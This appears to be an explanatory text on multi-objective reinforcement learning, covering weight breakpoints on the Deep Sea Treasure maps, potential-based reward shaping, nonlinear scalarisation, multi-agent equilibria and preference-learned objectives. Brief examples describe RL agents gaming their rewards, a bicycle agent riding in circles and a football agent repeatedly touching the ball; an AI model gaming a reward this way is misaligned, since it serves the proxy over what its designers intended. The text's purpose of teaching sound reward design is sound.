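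Seven of the nine breakpoints are at 0.2 or below. Raising w from 0.05 to 0.21 changes the optimal policy from the one-step route to the fourteen-step route, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 changes nothing, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. At w = 1, steps carry no penalty, and the nineteen-step route ties with every detour to the same treasure. This is one reason to keep all weights positive. If they are, a policy that dominates another always scores higher, so the optimal policy is never a dominated one.

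Uneven breakpoints also make it hard to find all the routes by trying different weights. Shah and Jeewa (2025) conclude in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* that choosing weights that sample an entire Pareto front is complex. They spaced the weights 0.1 apart in their experiments. On the convex map, that spacing finds five of the ten routes, or six if the tie at w = 0.2 goes to the thirteen-step route. The narrowest range in the table, for the five-step route, is 0.014 wide. Mannion and colleagues spaced their 100 pairs of weights about 0.010 apart, close enough for at least one pair to fall within every range.

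### The best score as a function of the weights

Each route's score, −n + w(n + T), is a straight line in w. The best attainable score at each w is the highest of these ten lines, so it is a piecewise-linear convex function of w. Its slope increases at every breakpoint, from 2 to 37, 63, 85 and so on up to 143.

The best score never jumps as the weights change. At w = 0.2 the thirteen-step and fourteen-step routes both score 12, so switching between them leaves the score unchanged, although the treasure rises from 112 to 116. Convexity also means the best score halfway between two sets of weights is at most the average of the best scores at those two. For example, the best scores at w = 0.1 and w = 0.3 are 1.5 and 25, which average 13.25, while the best score at w = 0.2 is 12. It is below the average because each route's score at 0.2 is the average of its scores at 0.1 and 0.3, and no route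 is best at both.

With three objectives, the breakpoints become boundaries between regions on a map of possible weights. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes such a map for a task where a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. If the weight on fuel is high enough, the optimal policy is to collect nothing. For other weights, it favours one ore, the other, or whichever the cart can collect quickly.

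Natarajan and Tadepalli's 2005 method stores each learned policy with its value vector. When the weights change, it resumes learning from the stored policy that scores highest under the new weights.

### Changes that leave the optimum alone

Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling the weight on treasure has the same effect on the ranking as halving the weight on time. If the weights on time and treasure start at (0.9, 0.1), the two changes give (0.9, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.1). Both become (0.818, 0.182) when scaled to sum to 1, and the table gives the thirteen-step route for both.

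A change in the weights that stays between two breakpoints also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If a policy is optimal at two sets of weights, it is also optimal at every set on the straight line between them. Each policy's score at a point in between is the same weighted average of its scores at the two ends, and no other policy beats the optimal one at either end. A designer who finds the same optimal route at w = 0.22 and w = 0.32 therefore doesn't need to check w = 0.27.

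Weights also make no difference when the objectives do not conflict. If all ten treasures were worth 1, the one-step route would be best on both time and treasure and would stay optimal under any positive weights. The weight on an objective also has no effect if every policy gets the same total on it.

A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the optimal policy stays the same over ranges of weights between breakpoints. These ranges can disappear when actions are continuous. Suppose the agent sets the speed x of a car, earns x for progress and loses x² for fuel. With weights a and b, the total ax − bx² is highest at x = a/(2b), so any change in the ratio of the weights changes the optimal speed. Geometrically, the region of achievable values has a curved edge, so tilting the line of equal total reward even slightly moves the point where it touches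 the region.

### Raising one weight cannot lower that objective

The breakpoints of a large task are usually unknown, but one can still say in which direction the optimum moves. Let π be optimal under w and π′ optimal under w′, where w and w′ are again full lists of weights. Then

w·J(π) ≥ w·J(π′) and w′·J(π′) ≥ w′·J(π).

Adding these inequalities and collecting terms gives

(w′ − w)·(J(π′) − J(π)) ≥ 0.

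If only one weight rises, w′ − w is zero for all other objectives, so the optimal policy's value on the objective whose weight rose must rise or stay the same. Rescaling the weights afterwards to add up to 1 does not change this, because it does not affect the ranking of policies.

Before the change, π had the highest total under w. So if π′ is better than π on the objective whose weight rose, it must be no better on the weighted total of the others. With two objectives, this means the second cannot improve. With three or more, some of the others may improve as long as their weighted total does not.

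The result does not determine how large the gain will be. On the convex map, raising w from 0.05 to 0.06 adds 33 to the treasure the optimal policy collects, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 adds nothing.

Raising the weight on one objective can also reduce how much of it the optimal policy produces if other weights rise at the same time. Suppose a reservoir operator has two policies, worth (10, 0, 6) and (8, 5, 0) on power, irrigation and flood protection. With equal weights of 1, the first policy is better, by 16 to 13. With weights of 3, 4 and 1, the second is better, by 44 to 36. Power's share of the total weight has risen from 0.333 to 0.375, but the optimal policy produces less power because the weight on irrigation rose even more.

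The inequality applies to optimal policies, so trained agents can violate it. If a designer raises only the weight on safety and the new agent has a lower expected value on safety than the old one, at least one of them has not learned an optimal policy. Measured safety may also fall by chance in a sample of test runs.

### The cost of training on the wrong weights

Designers rarely know exactly which weights express what they want. Suppose the right weights are w, but the agent trains on w′ and learns the optimal policy π′ for those. Judged by w, the loss is w·(J(π) − J(π′)), where π is optimal under w. Under w′, π′ scores at least as high as π, so w′·(J(π) − J(π′)) is zero or negative. Subtracting it cannot make the loss smaller, which gives an upper limit:

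loss ≤ (w − w′)·(J(π) − J(π′)).

In the earlier example, the agent trained at weights (0.9, 0.1) took the seven-step route instead of the fourteen-step route, a loss of 6.5 at the intended weights (0.7, 0.3). The weights differ by (−0.2, 0.2) and the value vectors by (−7, 38), so the limit is 1.4 + 7.6 = 9. The remaining 2.5 is the loss from the opposite mistake, taking the fourteen-step route at (0.9, 0.1), where it scores −1 and the seven-step route scores 1.5. The limit always equals the sum of the losses from the two opposite mistakes. Neither loss can be negative, which also shows why the expression in the previous inequality can't be.

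A designer who doesn't know the two policies can still use the limit if they know how widely the outcomes range. The ten routes differ by at most 18 steps and 123 treasure points, so moving an amount d of weight between time and treasure can lose at most 141d points. An error of 0.01 loses at most 1.41 points, even if it changes which route is optimal.

The actual loss near a breakpoint is often much lower. If the intended treasure weight is 0.05 and the agent trains at 0.06, it takes three steps to a treasure worth 34 instead of one step to a treasure worth 1. Under the intended weights, the two routes score −1.15 and −0.9, so the loss is only 0.25. Such a small change in weight switches the route because the two routes are almost equally good under the intended weights.

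This is reassuring only if the weighted sum captures what the designer wants. If the submarine had air for only two steps, the three-step route would be a disaster, but the loss in the weighted sum would still be 0.25.

### Routes that no weights can select

The original Deep Sea Treasure map has ten treasures in the same locations as the convex map, and reaching them takes the same numbers of steps, but they are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. Again no route dominates another, but only the shortest and longest routes are ever optimal under a weighted sum.

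These two routes tie at w = 18/141, or about 0.128. The table shows how all ten routes score at this weight. The last column gives the average treasure of an agent that chooses at random between the shortest and the longest route, with the odds set so that its average number of steps matches the row's.

| Steps | Treasure | Score at w ≈ 0.128 | Average treasure from mixing the two extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
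| 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2.4 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | −4.0 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | −5.5 | 42 |
| 8 | 8 | −6.0 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | −5.8 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | −8.3 | 83 |
| 14 | 50 | −5.8 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | −5.4 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | −0.7 | 124 |

At the breakpoint, the eight middle routes score at least 1.6 points below the one-step and nineteen-step routes, and no other weight makes any of them optimal. A route's score changes with w at a rate of n + T. The one-step route has the lowest rate, so when w falls, it loses the least and its lead over the middle routes grows. When w rises, the nineteen-step route gains the most, so its lead over them grows instead.

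The treasure values explain the difference from the convex map. On the convex map, each extra step adds less treasure than the one before, so it makes sense to stop somewhere along the way. On the original map, the first two extra steps add 1 to the treasure and the last two add 50, so a step penalty small enough to justify going past the nearest treasure also justifies going to the furthest.

When the routes are plotted on a graph, the eight middle ones lie in a dent between the two extremes, so a straight line moved in from outside touches an extreme before it can reach any of them. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for the general fact, already well known at the time, that weighted sums reach all parts of a Pareto front only if the front is convex. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective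 reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) makes the same point about reinforcement learning and argues that a learning system should produce a set of policies approximating the front. Spacing the weights more closely finds routes that are optimal only for a narrow range of weights, like the five-step route on the convex map, but it can't find a route that isn't optimal for any weights.

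A breakpoint calculated for one discount factor can be badly wrong for another. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained agents on the original map with eleven pairs of weights and found only the two extreme routes. The seven pairs with the most weight on treasure led to one route and the other four to the other, so the switch falls between w = 0.3 and w = 0.4. This is well above the undiscounted breakpoint of 0.128 because they used a discount factor of 0.9. With that discount, the treasure worth 124 counts for only 18.6 when the submarine reaches it on the nineteenth step, while the penalties for the nineteen steps total 8.6, which moves the breakpoint to 0.303.

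### Filling the gap by randomising

An agent that may randomise can do better than the middle routes. Suppose it takes the nineteen-step route with probability 4/9 and the one-step route otherwise. On average, it then takes 9 steps, the same as the nine-step route, but collects 55.7 in treasure instead of 16. According to the last column of the table, each of the eight middle routes is dominated by some mixture in this way. The agent needs to randomise only once, when it chooses between down and right in the start cell.

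Whether the middle routes count as Pareto optimal therefore depends on which policies the designer allows. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Pareto front is guaranteed to be convex if policies may randomise. Without randomness it may not be convex, but people often prefer deterministic policies because they are safer, easier to interpret or easier to hold to account. *Reinforcement learning of pareto-optimal multiobjective policies using steering* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2015) points out that policies that change over time may also dominate fixed deterministic ones. For instance, the submarine could follow a schedule that takes the long route in four of every nine runs.

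Both solutions fill the gap only on average. The averages are nine steps and a treasure of 55.7, but each run either takes one step and collects 1 or takes nineteen steps and collects 124. This suits an operator who adds up the treasure over hundreds of trips, but not one who needs every trip to take at most ten steps, because four trips in nine will break the limit. For the second operator, the nine-step route with its treasure of 16 is a sensible choice that no weights can select.

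Weights cannot select a particular mixture either. At the breakpoint, the two extremes and all their mixtures tie, so an agent trained there may end up with any of them. On either side, only one extreme is optimal. A designer who wants a mixture can set its probabilities directly. Combining the objectives nonlinearly can instead reach some of the middle routes.

### Units matter as much as weights

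Measuring treasure on the convex map in units a tenth as large would make every treasure value ten times as high. This would affect the scores in the same way as multiplying the treasure weight by ten. All nine breakpoints would move below 0.1, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the optimal route would change from the seven-step route to the nineteen-step route, even though the sea and the submarine were the same. Dividing the treasure weight by ten would restore the original choice.

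Li and colleagues warn that when one objective is on a much larger scale than the others, the designer may have to adjust the weights several times to get the intended balance. Changing an objective's units does not change the Pareto front, however, because whether one policy dominates another depends only on which has the higher value on each objective.

The breakpoints also crowd below 0.2 partly because of the units used for time. If each step takes ten seconds and the time reward is −10 per step instead of −1, the same nine switches between the same ten routes occur at treasure weights of 0.38, 0.45, 0.5, 0.56, 0.63, 0.67, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.91. A change from 0.5 to 0.9, which had no effect before, now starts at one breakpoint and passes five more, so nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a change is large or small.

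Whether a change in weights changes the optimal policy depends on how much each objective varies between policies. If every treasure on the convex map were worth 1,000 more, treasure would account for nearly all of the score at most weights, but the breakpoints would stay where they are because all ten routes would gain the same 1,000. The breakpoints depend on how the differences in treasure among the competing policies compare with the differences in steps. Software that automatically rescales each reward changes those differences, and so changes the effective weights even if the designer leaves the stated ones alone.

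## Is shaping still harmless when there are several objectives?

Unlike rescaling an objective, potential-based shaping does not change the effective weights, because it changes that objective's value by the same amount for every policy. Mannion and colleagues used this fact to prove that shaping preserves the Pareto front, and ran an experiment that combined shaping with many different weights. The guarantee is weaker when the designer combines objectives nonlinearly or when several agents learn at once.

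### A potential for each objective

Suppose each objective c has its own potential Φ_c, and the designer adds the matching shaping term to that component of the reward vector. The potentials cancel in each component as they do for a single reward, so

J′_c(π) = J_c(π) − Φ_c(s₀).

The shift may differ between objectives, but it is the same for every policy. Dominance depends on comparing policies one objective at a time, and subtracting the same number from both sides of a comparison leaves the result the same. Shaping therefore does not change which policies dominate others, so the Pareto front contains the same policies.

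For example, let the treasure potential be 6 at the start and 0 at the end of every run. The seven-step route on the convex map moves from (−7, 78) to (−7, 72), and the fourteen-step route from (−14, 116) to (−14, 110). All the points shift equally in the same direction, so a dent in the front keeps its shape. Shaping therefore cannot help a weighted sum select the middle routes of the original map.

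Each potential must still be zero where a run ends. Mannion and colleagues suggest that, instead of setting it to zero in every final state, the designer can let the agent make one extra move into an absorbing state whose potential is zero. This move earns no task reward, but its shaping reward subtracts the final state's potential, so the designer can give the goal a high potential without changing the task.

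Designers can also combine the objectives first and add a single shaping term to the weighted sum. That is ordinary shaping of a single reward, so it is safe for the same reason. If they shape the components first and then apply weights, the value of a policy is

w·J(π) − w·Φ(s₀),

where Φ(s₀) is now a list with one start potential for each objective. The second term depends on the weights but not on the policy. Changing the weights therefore changes the gap between two policies by as much as it would without shaping, and every breakpoint stays where it was.

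Mannion and colleagues expect separate potentials to work better when the objectives are only weakly correlated, and a single potential to suit objectives that are strongly correlated or tasks where separate potentials are hard to design. They did not compare the two methods under equal conditions. Separate potentials have the advantage of also working with algorithms that never combine the objectives into one number.

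### Shaping and weights in one experiment

On each of the two Deep Sea Treasure maps, Mannion and colleagues trained Q-learning agents under 100 pairs of weights in three conditions: without shaping, with a good potential and with a poor one. They ran every condition 30 times. The good potential shaped the treasure component and guided the submarine along the best routes. Its values were highest near the most valuable treasures. The poor potential shaped the weighted sum and pulled the submarine towards the top right corner, far from any treasure.

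They scored each condition by its hypervolume. For two objectives, this is the area of the region that the learned policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point, here 25 steps and no treasure. On the original map, the nineteen-step route takes 6 fewer steps than the reference point and collects treasure worth 124, so it covers an area of 6 × 124 = 744. The one-step route adds a strip 18 steps wide and 1 treasure point high, which brings the total to 762. All ten routes together cover 1,155.

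| Map | Condition | Routes at the end of training | Hypervolume | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No shaping | 2 | 762 | 1,155 |
| Original | Good potential | 2 | 762 | 1,155 |
| Original | Poor potential | 2 | 762 | 1,155 |
| Convex | No shaping | 10 | 2,166 | 2,166 |
| Convex | Good potential | 10 | 2,166 | 2,166 |
| Convex | Poor potential | 10 | 2,166 | 2,166 |

The two routes on the original map are the shortest and the longest, which are the only ones a weighted sum can select. Agents with the good potential reached the final result sooner than unshaped agents, and agents with the poor potential reached it later.

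On the original map, the good potential also raised the hypervolume above 762 for part of training, because the agents were trying some of the middle routes, which lie close to the path the potential encouraged. They abandoned these routes as their estimates improved, since no weights make them optimal. Someone who stopped training at that stage could have concluded that shaping had enlarged the set of policies available to a weighted sum.

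The matching totals are weaker evidence than they look, because they show which routes the 100 pairs of weights produced together, not which route each pair produced. The good potential gives each treasure cell a potential equal to its treasure. If shaping did not subtract that potential at the end, each treasure would count twice, which would have the same effect as doubling its weight. The breakpoints would all move, but the same 100 pairs would still produce all ten routes on the convex map. The proof is therefore better evidence that shaping leaves the best route for each pair of weights unchanged.

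### When the objectives are multiplied

A designer may prefer a policy that does reasonably well on every objective to one that does very well on some and badly on others. A weighted sum does not express that preference, so a designer might use the product of the reward components instead, which Mannion and colleagues list among the common alternatives. With a product, shaping can reverse the choice between two policies even though it leaves the Pareto front intact.

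Suppose policies are ranked by the product of their values on two objectives. Policy A has the value vector (2, 8) and policy B has (4, 5), so the products are 16 and 20, and B is better. Shaping the first objective with a potential of −10 at the start and 0 at the end adds 10 to both policies' values on that objective. A becomes (12, 8), with a product of 96, and B becomes (14, 5), with a product of 70, so A is now better.

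The product depends on proportional differences. Before shaping, B had twice as much as A on the first objective, which outweighed having 37.5% less on the second. After shaping, B has only 17% more on the first, too little to outweigh its deficit on the second. Shifting both objectives equally would not restore B's lead. With 10 added to each component, A scores 12 × 18 = 216 and B scores 14 × 15 = 210.

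Taking the lower of the two values also favours balanced policies, and shaping can reverse that choice too. Without shaping, A scores 2 and B scores 4. After the shift of 10 on the first objective, A scores 8 and B scores 5. An equal shift on both objectives would be harmless here, because it would change every policy's lower value by the same amount.

### Moving the reference point

The remedy is to measure values from a reference point that shifts by the same amount as they do. Many nonlinear rules need a reference point anyway. Multiplying the submarine's raw totals, for example, makes little sense because its time reward is negative. With a reference point of 25 steps and no treasure, the nine-step route on the convex map scores (25 − 9) × 92 = 1,472, and the eight-step route scores (25 − 8) × 86 = 1,462. A start potential of −20 on treasure adds 20 to both treasure totals. The scores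 become 16 × 112 = 1,792 and 17 × 106 = 1,802, so the eight-step route now scores higher. Raising the reference point's treasure value by 20 as well restores the original scores.

In general, a rule that depends only on the difference between a policy's value vector and a reference vector z is unaffected if z also shifts by −Φ(s₀):

[J(π) − Φ(s₀)] − [z − Φ(s₀)] = J(π) − z.

A reference point shifts automatically with the policies' values if the designer sets it to the worst or best value on each objective among a fixed set of policies, computed from shaped values. Designers must manually adjust a limit that comes from outside the task, such as a maximum of ten steps. They can avoid this adjustment by setting all the potentials to zero in the start state as well as at the end, because shaping then adds nothing to the value of any policy.

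### Judging each run separately

A designer with a nonlinear rule must also decide when to apply it. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, distinguish applying the rule to a policy's average return vector from applying it to each run's return vector and then averaging the results. Applying it to each run suits tasks where every run needs a good balance among the objectives.

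In one example, an agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. It then chooses whether to add (4, 0) or (0, 4), and its score is the lower of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward can always choose the other one and score 4, while one that doesn't averages 2. The best action therefore depends on the rewards already collected as well as on the current state.

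A start potential of −8 on the first objective would mislead even the agent that remembers, if it judged runs by their shaped totals. By the end of a run, the shaped total on that objective is 8 higher than the true total. After receiving (4, 0), the agent still does best to add (0, 4), for a shaped total of (12, 4). After receiving (0, 4), adding (4, 0) gives (12, 4), but adding (0, 4) gives (8, 8), which has the higher minimum. So the agent adds (0, 4) in either case. Its true totals are (4, 4) in half the runs and (0, 8) in the other half, for an average score of 2 instead of 4.

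The error disappears if the agent applies the rule to its unshaped totals. In an undiscounted task, the designer can give the agent the resulting score as a single reward at the end of the run, treat the running totals as part of the state, and then shape that reward in the ordinary way. Vamplew and Foale point out that such an agent still needs to observe its rewards after training, or estimate them with a learned model, because its choices depend on the totals so far.

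Shaping shifts the return of a run that starts in s₀ by −Φ(s₀). If the start state varies and the rule applies to each run, the reference point therefore has to shift by that run's −Φ(s₀), not by the average over start states.

### Several agents learning at once

When several agents act in the same environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be worse than others for everyone.

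Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria, even if each agent has a different potential. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of the same result while the paper was under review. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem, in which shaping shifts the value of all its policies equally. Its best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which every agent is making a best response. Lu and colleagues also proved the converse, that for shaping of any other form there may be a game in which an equilibrium of the shaped version is not an equilibrium of the original.

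Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two agents each choose between a north room and a south room. They earn 10 each if they meet in the north room, 8 each if they meet in the south room and nothing if they miss each other. Both meetings are equilibria, because an agent that switches rooms alone gets nothing. A potential that favours the south room can draw both agents there early in training. By the time their value estimates have adjusted to the shaping reward, each has learned that the other goes south, so neither gains by switching alone.

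Mannion and colleagues studied the effect in a simulation of ten electricity generators that had to meet demand over 24 hours. Nine learning agents each set the output of one generator every hour, and the tenth generator covered the shortfall. All the agents received the same reward, a weighted sum of fuel cost, emissions and a penalty for pushing the tenth generator beyond its limits. The researchers used five sets of weights to vary the balance between cost and emissions.

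The researchers compared no shaping with three potentials. They describe one as encouraging high output, one as encouraging low output, and a mixed one as encouraging low output from four generators and high output from the other five. But the printed formula for the "high" potential gives lower values at higher output, and the formula for the "low" potential does the reverse, so the names are best read as labels rather than descriptions. This mismatch does not affect the comparison with unshaped agents.

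In a second experiment, the generators ran continuously for 480,000 simulated hours with a single set of weights (0.25 on cost, 0.25 on emissions and 0.5 on the penalty). The second half of that period was the test. The table shows averages over 30 runs. Lower is better in every column, including hypervolume, because the agents are trying to minimise both cost and emissions.

| Potential | Hypervolume, 24-hour task (× 10¹¹) | Cost, continuous task (billion dollars) | Emissions, continuous task (billion pounds) |
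|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9.86 | 27.5 | 3.89 |
| Mixed | 9.99 | 28.0 | 3.82 |
| None | 10.57 | 28.2 | 4.06 |
| Low | 12.66 | 29.6 | 5.68 |

In the 24-hour task, the difference between the high and mixed potentials was not statistically significant, but both did better than no shaping. The low potential did worse. In the continuous task, it raised emissions by 40% compared with no shaping.

In the continuous task, the choice of potential also changed the trade-off between objectives, much as a change of weights might have. The high potential gave the lowest cost and the mixed potential the lowest emissions, although the weights were identical. Mannion and colleagues suggest that designers could use potentials to favour one objective over another. That would be an unreliable substitute for weights, since the theory does not predict which equilibrium a given potential will lead to.

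The study attributes the differences to the agents reaching different equilibria, but it did not check whether the final policies were equilibria. Incomplete learning could also have contributed. Each agent still chose a random action 5% of the time in the 24-hour task, and nobody knows the true Pareto front of this problem.

The comparison is clearer on a smaller problem whose Pareto front is known. In *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Mannion, Duggan and Howley simulated 50 tourists choosing among five sections of a beach. The group's reward depended on how close each section was to its ideal number of visitors and on how evenly it mixed two types of tourist. They calculated the outcome of every possible distribution of tourists and found 12 Pareto-optimal results.

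Over 50 training runs, unshaped agents found none of the 12 best results. With a potential that drew all the tourists to the middle section, the agents found 10. This helped because the best results put most of the tourists in one section and leave the others uncrowded. With a potential that spread the tourists evenly, the agents found only one. All the agents trained with equal weights on the two objectives. The count includes results they reached at any time during training, so it measures how well shaping guided their exploration and is weak evidence of where they settled.

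The advantage shrank in a version with 100 tourists and 19 optimal results, none of which these three groups found. The middle potential still brought the agents closer to the front, with an average hypervolume (higher is better) of 2.85 out of a possible 3.35, compared with 2.16 without shaping. The even-spread potential lowered the average to 1.97, so a poor potential can leave a group of agents worse off than no shaping.

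### Weights for objectives learned from comparisons

So far, the designer has known the reward vector and added something to it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a program instead infers the reward from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to several objectives. A person may say that one run is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in a different respect.

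In this model, the chance of preferring one run over the other depends on the sum of their reward differences across objectives, and the chance of calling them incomparable depends on how unevenly those differences are spread. Two reward vectors that give the same sums and spreads therefore produce the same answer probabilities, so even unlimited comparisons can identify the vector only up to a transformation that preserves both.

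Unlike shaping, this ambiguity can change which policies a given set of weights selects, because a learned vector may be a mixture of the true objectives. If r′ = Mr, where the matrix M describes the mixing, then

w·r′ = (Mᵀw)·r.

Applying weights w to the learned objectives is the same as applying Mᵀw to the true ones, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. In the simplest case, a change of units, each weight is multiplied by its own factor.

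With two objectives, Drago and colleagues show that only two things remain unknown: which objective is which, and a scale factor c. The scale factor arises because comparisons cannot separate the size of a conflict between objectives from the person's sensitivity to it, so the designer has to assume a sensitivity. Once the labels are matched, a weight w on a learned objective acts as a weight of

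0.5 + c(w − 0.5)

on the true one. If the designer assumes twice the real sensitivity, c is 0.5 and all weights move halfway towards equality. Suppose the submarine's two objectives had been learned in this way. Weights of 0.9 on time and 0.1 on treasure would act like 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent would take the fourteen-step route instead of the seven-step one. Even the full range of learned weights from 0 to 1 would cover true treasure weights only from 0.25 to 0.75, which select just three of the ten routes on the convex map.

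Assuming too low a sensitivity makes c greater than 1 and exaggerates the weights. With c = 2, the learned weights 0.9 and 0.1 become 1.3 and −0.3, so the agent is penalised for collecting treasure. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a sensitivity at least as high as the real one, if the designer knows an upper limit for it.

With three objectives, the learned vector may also be a rotation of the true one, and infinitely many rotations fit the same answers. For d objectives, the weights translate as

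effective weights = 1/d + cUᵀ(w − 1/d),

where 1/d stands for a list of equal weights and U is the unknown rotation or reflection. Under one possible rotation with c = 1, each learned weight w becomes 2/3 − w. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then act like 0.17, 0.37 and 0.47, which reverses the designer's priorities. The resulting policy is still Pareto optimal for the true objectives, but it makes the wrong trade-off. Putting all the weight on the first learned objective would be worse. The effective weights would be −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so the agent would try to do badly on the first true objective.

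Equal weights are always safe, because the comparisons identify the sum of the objectives. Drago and colleagues also prove that, if c is at most 1, weights close enough to equality select policies that are Pareto optimal for the true objectives. With two objectives, all weights are close enough. With three, weights further from equality guarantee only approximate optimality: another policy might be better on all three objectives by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With more than three, the theorem gives no guarantee for weights further from equality.

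The researchers illustrated the difference on a five-by-five grid, with 5,000 comparisons from a simulated expert in each of ten runs. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones apart from constant shifts, once the researchers matched the labels. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two learned rewards. They set the expert's sensitivity to its true value in both cases, so a wrong scale factor did not cause this mixing.

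## Is an added reward term shaping or a second objective?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent two tasks at once: keeping a bicycle upright and riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments, as quoted in University of Toronto course slides, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

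Each circle brings the bicycle closer to a distant goal by the circle's diameter, then takes it the same distance back. If only the approach is rewarded, a lap with a radius of 50 metres earns the reward for 100 metres of progress. With a goal 1,000 metres away, ten laps earn as much progress reward as reaching it. The progress reward was meant as a hint, but it worked as a second objective, and the agent could get more of it by continuing to circle than by reaching the goal.

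### The coefficient β is a weight

Designers usually multiply an added term F by a coefficient β, so that the agent trains on R + βF. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π from the task reward and J_F(π) for its expected return from the added term. The value of the policy under the training reward is then

J_R(π) + βJ_F(π),

which is a weighted sum of two objectives with weights 1 and β.

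Suppose reaching the goal earns the cyclist 100, each metre of approach earns β, and there is no discounting. Riding straight there gives J_R = 100 and J_F = 1,000. Riding thirty laps at a radius of 50 metres before time runs out gives J_R = 0 and J_F = 3,000. Riding to the goal is better at β = 0.04, by 140 to 120, but circling is better at β = 0.06, by 180 to 160. The breakpoint is β = 0.05, where the 2,000 extra metres of approach earn as much as the 100 points lost by not reaching the goal.

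If F is instead potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal and zero wherever a run stops, both policies collect exactly 1,000 in shaping reward, so riding to the goal leads by 100 for any β. In general, J_F(π) = −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the weight on F doesn't change how policies rank. Multiplying F by β only replaces the potential Φ with βΦ, which is another valid potential.

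This holds only if β stays constant during a run. Murphy describes a 2020 method that multiplies the shaping term by a weight z(s, a), which can differ between states and actions. Suppose γ = 1, the potential is 0 in one state and 2 in another, and the weight is 1 when the agent moves from the first state to the second and 0.5 when it moves back. The agent gains 2 and then loses 1, so every round trip earns 1 point and the term is a second objective again, even though F is potential-based.

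### Comparing two paths of equal length

A designer can check an added term without knowing the optimal policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the total that potential-based shaping adds over any stretch of T steps:

γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start).

If F is potential-based, any two paths with the same start, end and number of steps must collect the same discounted total of F. One pair with different totals is therefore enough to prove that F is not potential-based. A few pairs with matching totals don't prove that it is, because every pair has to match.

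A robot is on a grid, and its goal is four cells to the right. The potential of each cell is minus the number of steps from it to the goal, and γ = 0.9. The robot can reach the cell diagonally above and to the right in two moves. Its distance to the goal goes from 4 to 3 and back to 4 if it moves right first, and from 4 to 5 and back to 4 if it moves up first.

- Right, then up: the shaping rewards are 1.3 and −0.6, with a discounted total of 1.3 − 0.54 = 0.76.
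- Up, then right: the shaping rewards are −0.5 and 1.4, with a discounted total of −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76.

The distance-based potential passes this test, but an energy penalty on the same grid fails if the cell above the robot is muddy. If moving onto mud uses 3 units of energy and any other move uses 1, the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for going right first and 3 + 0.9 = 3.9 for going up first. The penalty differs between routes, which is why a designer who cares about energy would want it. It therefore belongs among the objectives, with a weight that reflects how much energy matters.

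Novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, fail even when the two paths are identical. As Bahrpeyma notes, the bonus for a state typically shrinks as the agent visits it more often or learns to predict it better. The first trip along a corridor therefore earns more than the tenth.

A fixed penalty of 1 per step passes the comparison because paths of equal length receive the same total penalty. But like any constant added to every reward, it can change the optimal policy in tasks where runs end. For these tasks, we must also check that all complete runs from the same start have the same total of F, however long they are and wherever they stop. The cyclist's progress reward fails this check because its totals differ by 1,000 to 3,000.

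### A loop may earn something

It is tempting to use a simpler test and require F to add up to zero around every loop. Wiewiora writes that with potential-based shaping no cycle yields a net benefit. That is correct for γ = 1, but with discounting it needs qualifying. A loop of T steps that returns to state s collects

γᵀΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γᵀ)Φ(s),

which is positive if the potential of s is negative. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10, a loop of two steps earns 1.9.

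This brings no advantage, because the loop only delays shaping reward that the agent would have collected anyway. The same was true of standing still away from the goal in the earlier example. The zero-sum test would therefore reject a good shaping term, but comparing paths of equal length would not.

The simpler test is enough to catch gross errors. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it and let go repeatedly instead of trying to win. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that were not potential-based, and showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals.

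### Harmless changes in a known environment

A term that fails the path comparison may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular environment. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment, but a designer who knows the transition probabilities can find other reward changes that preserve it too.

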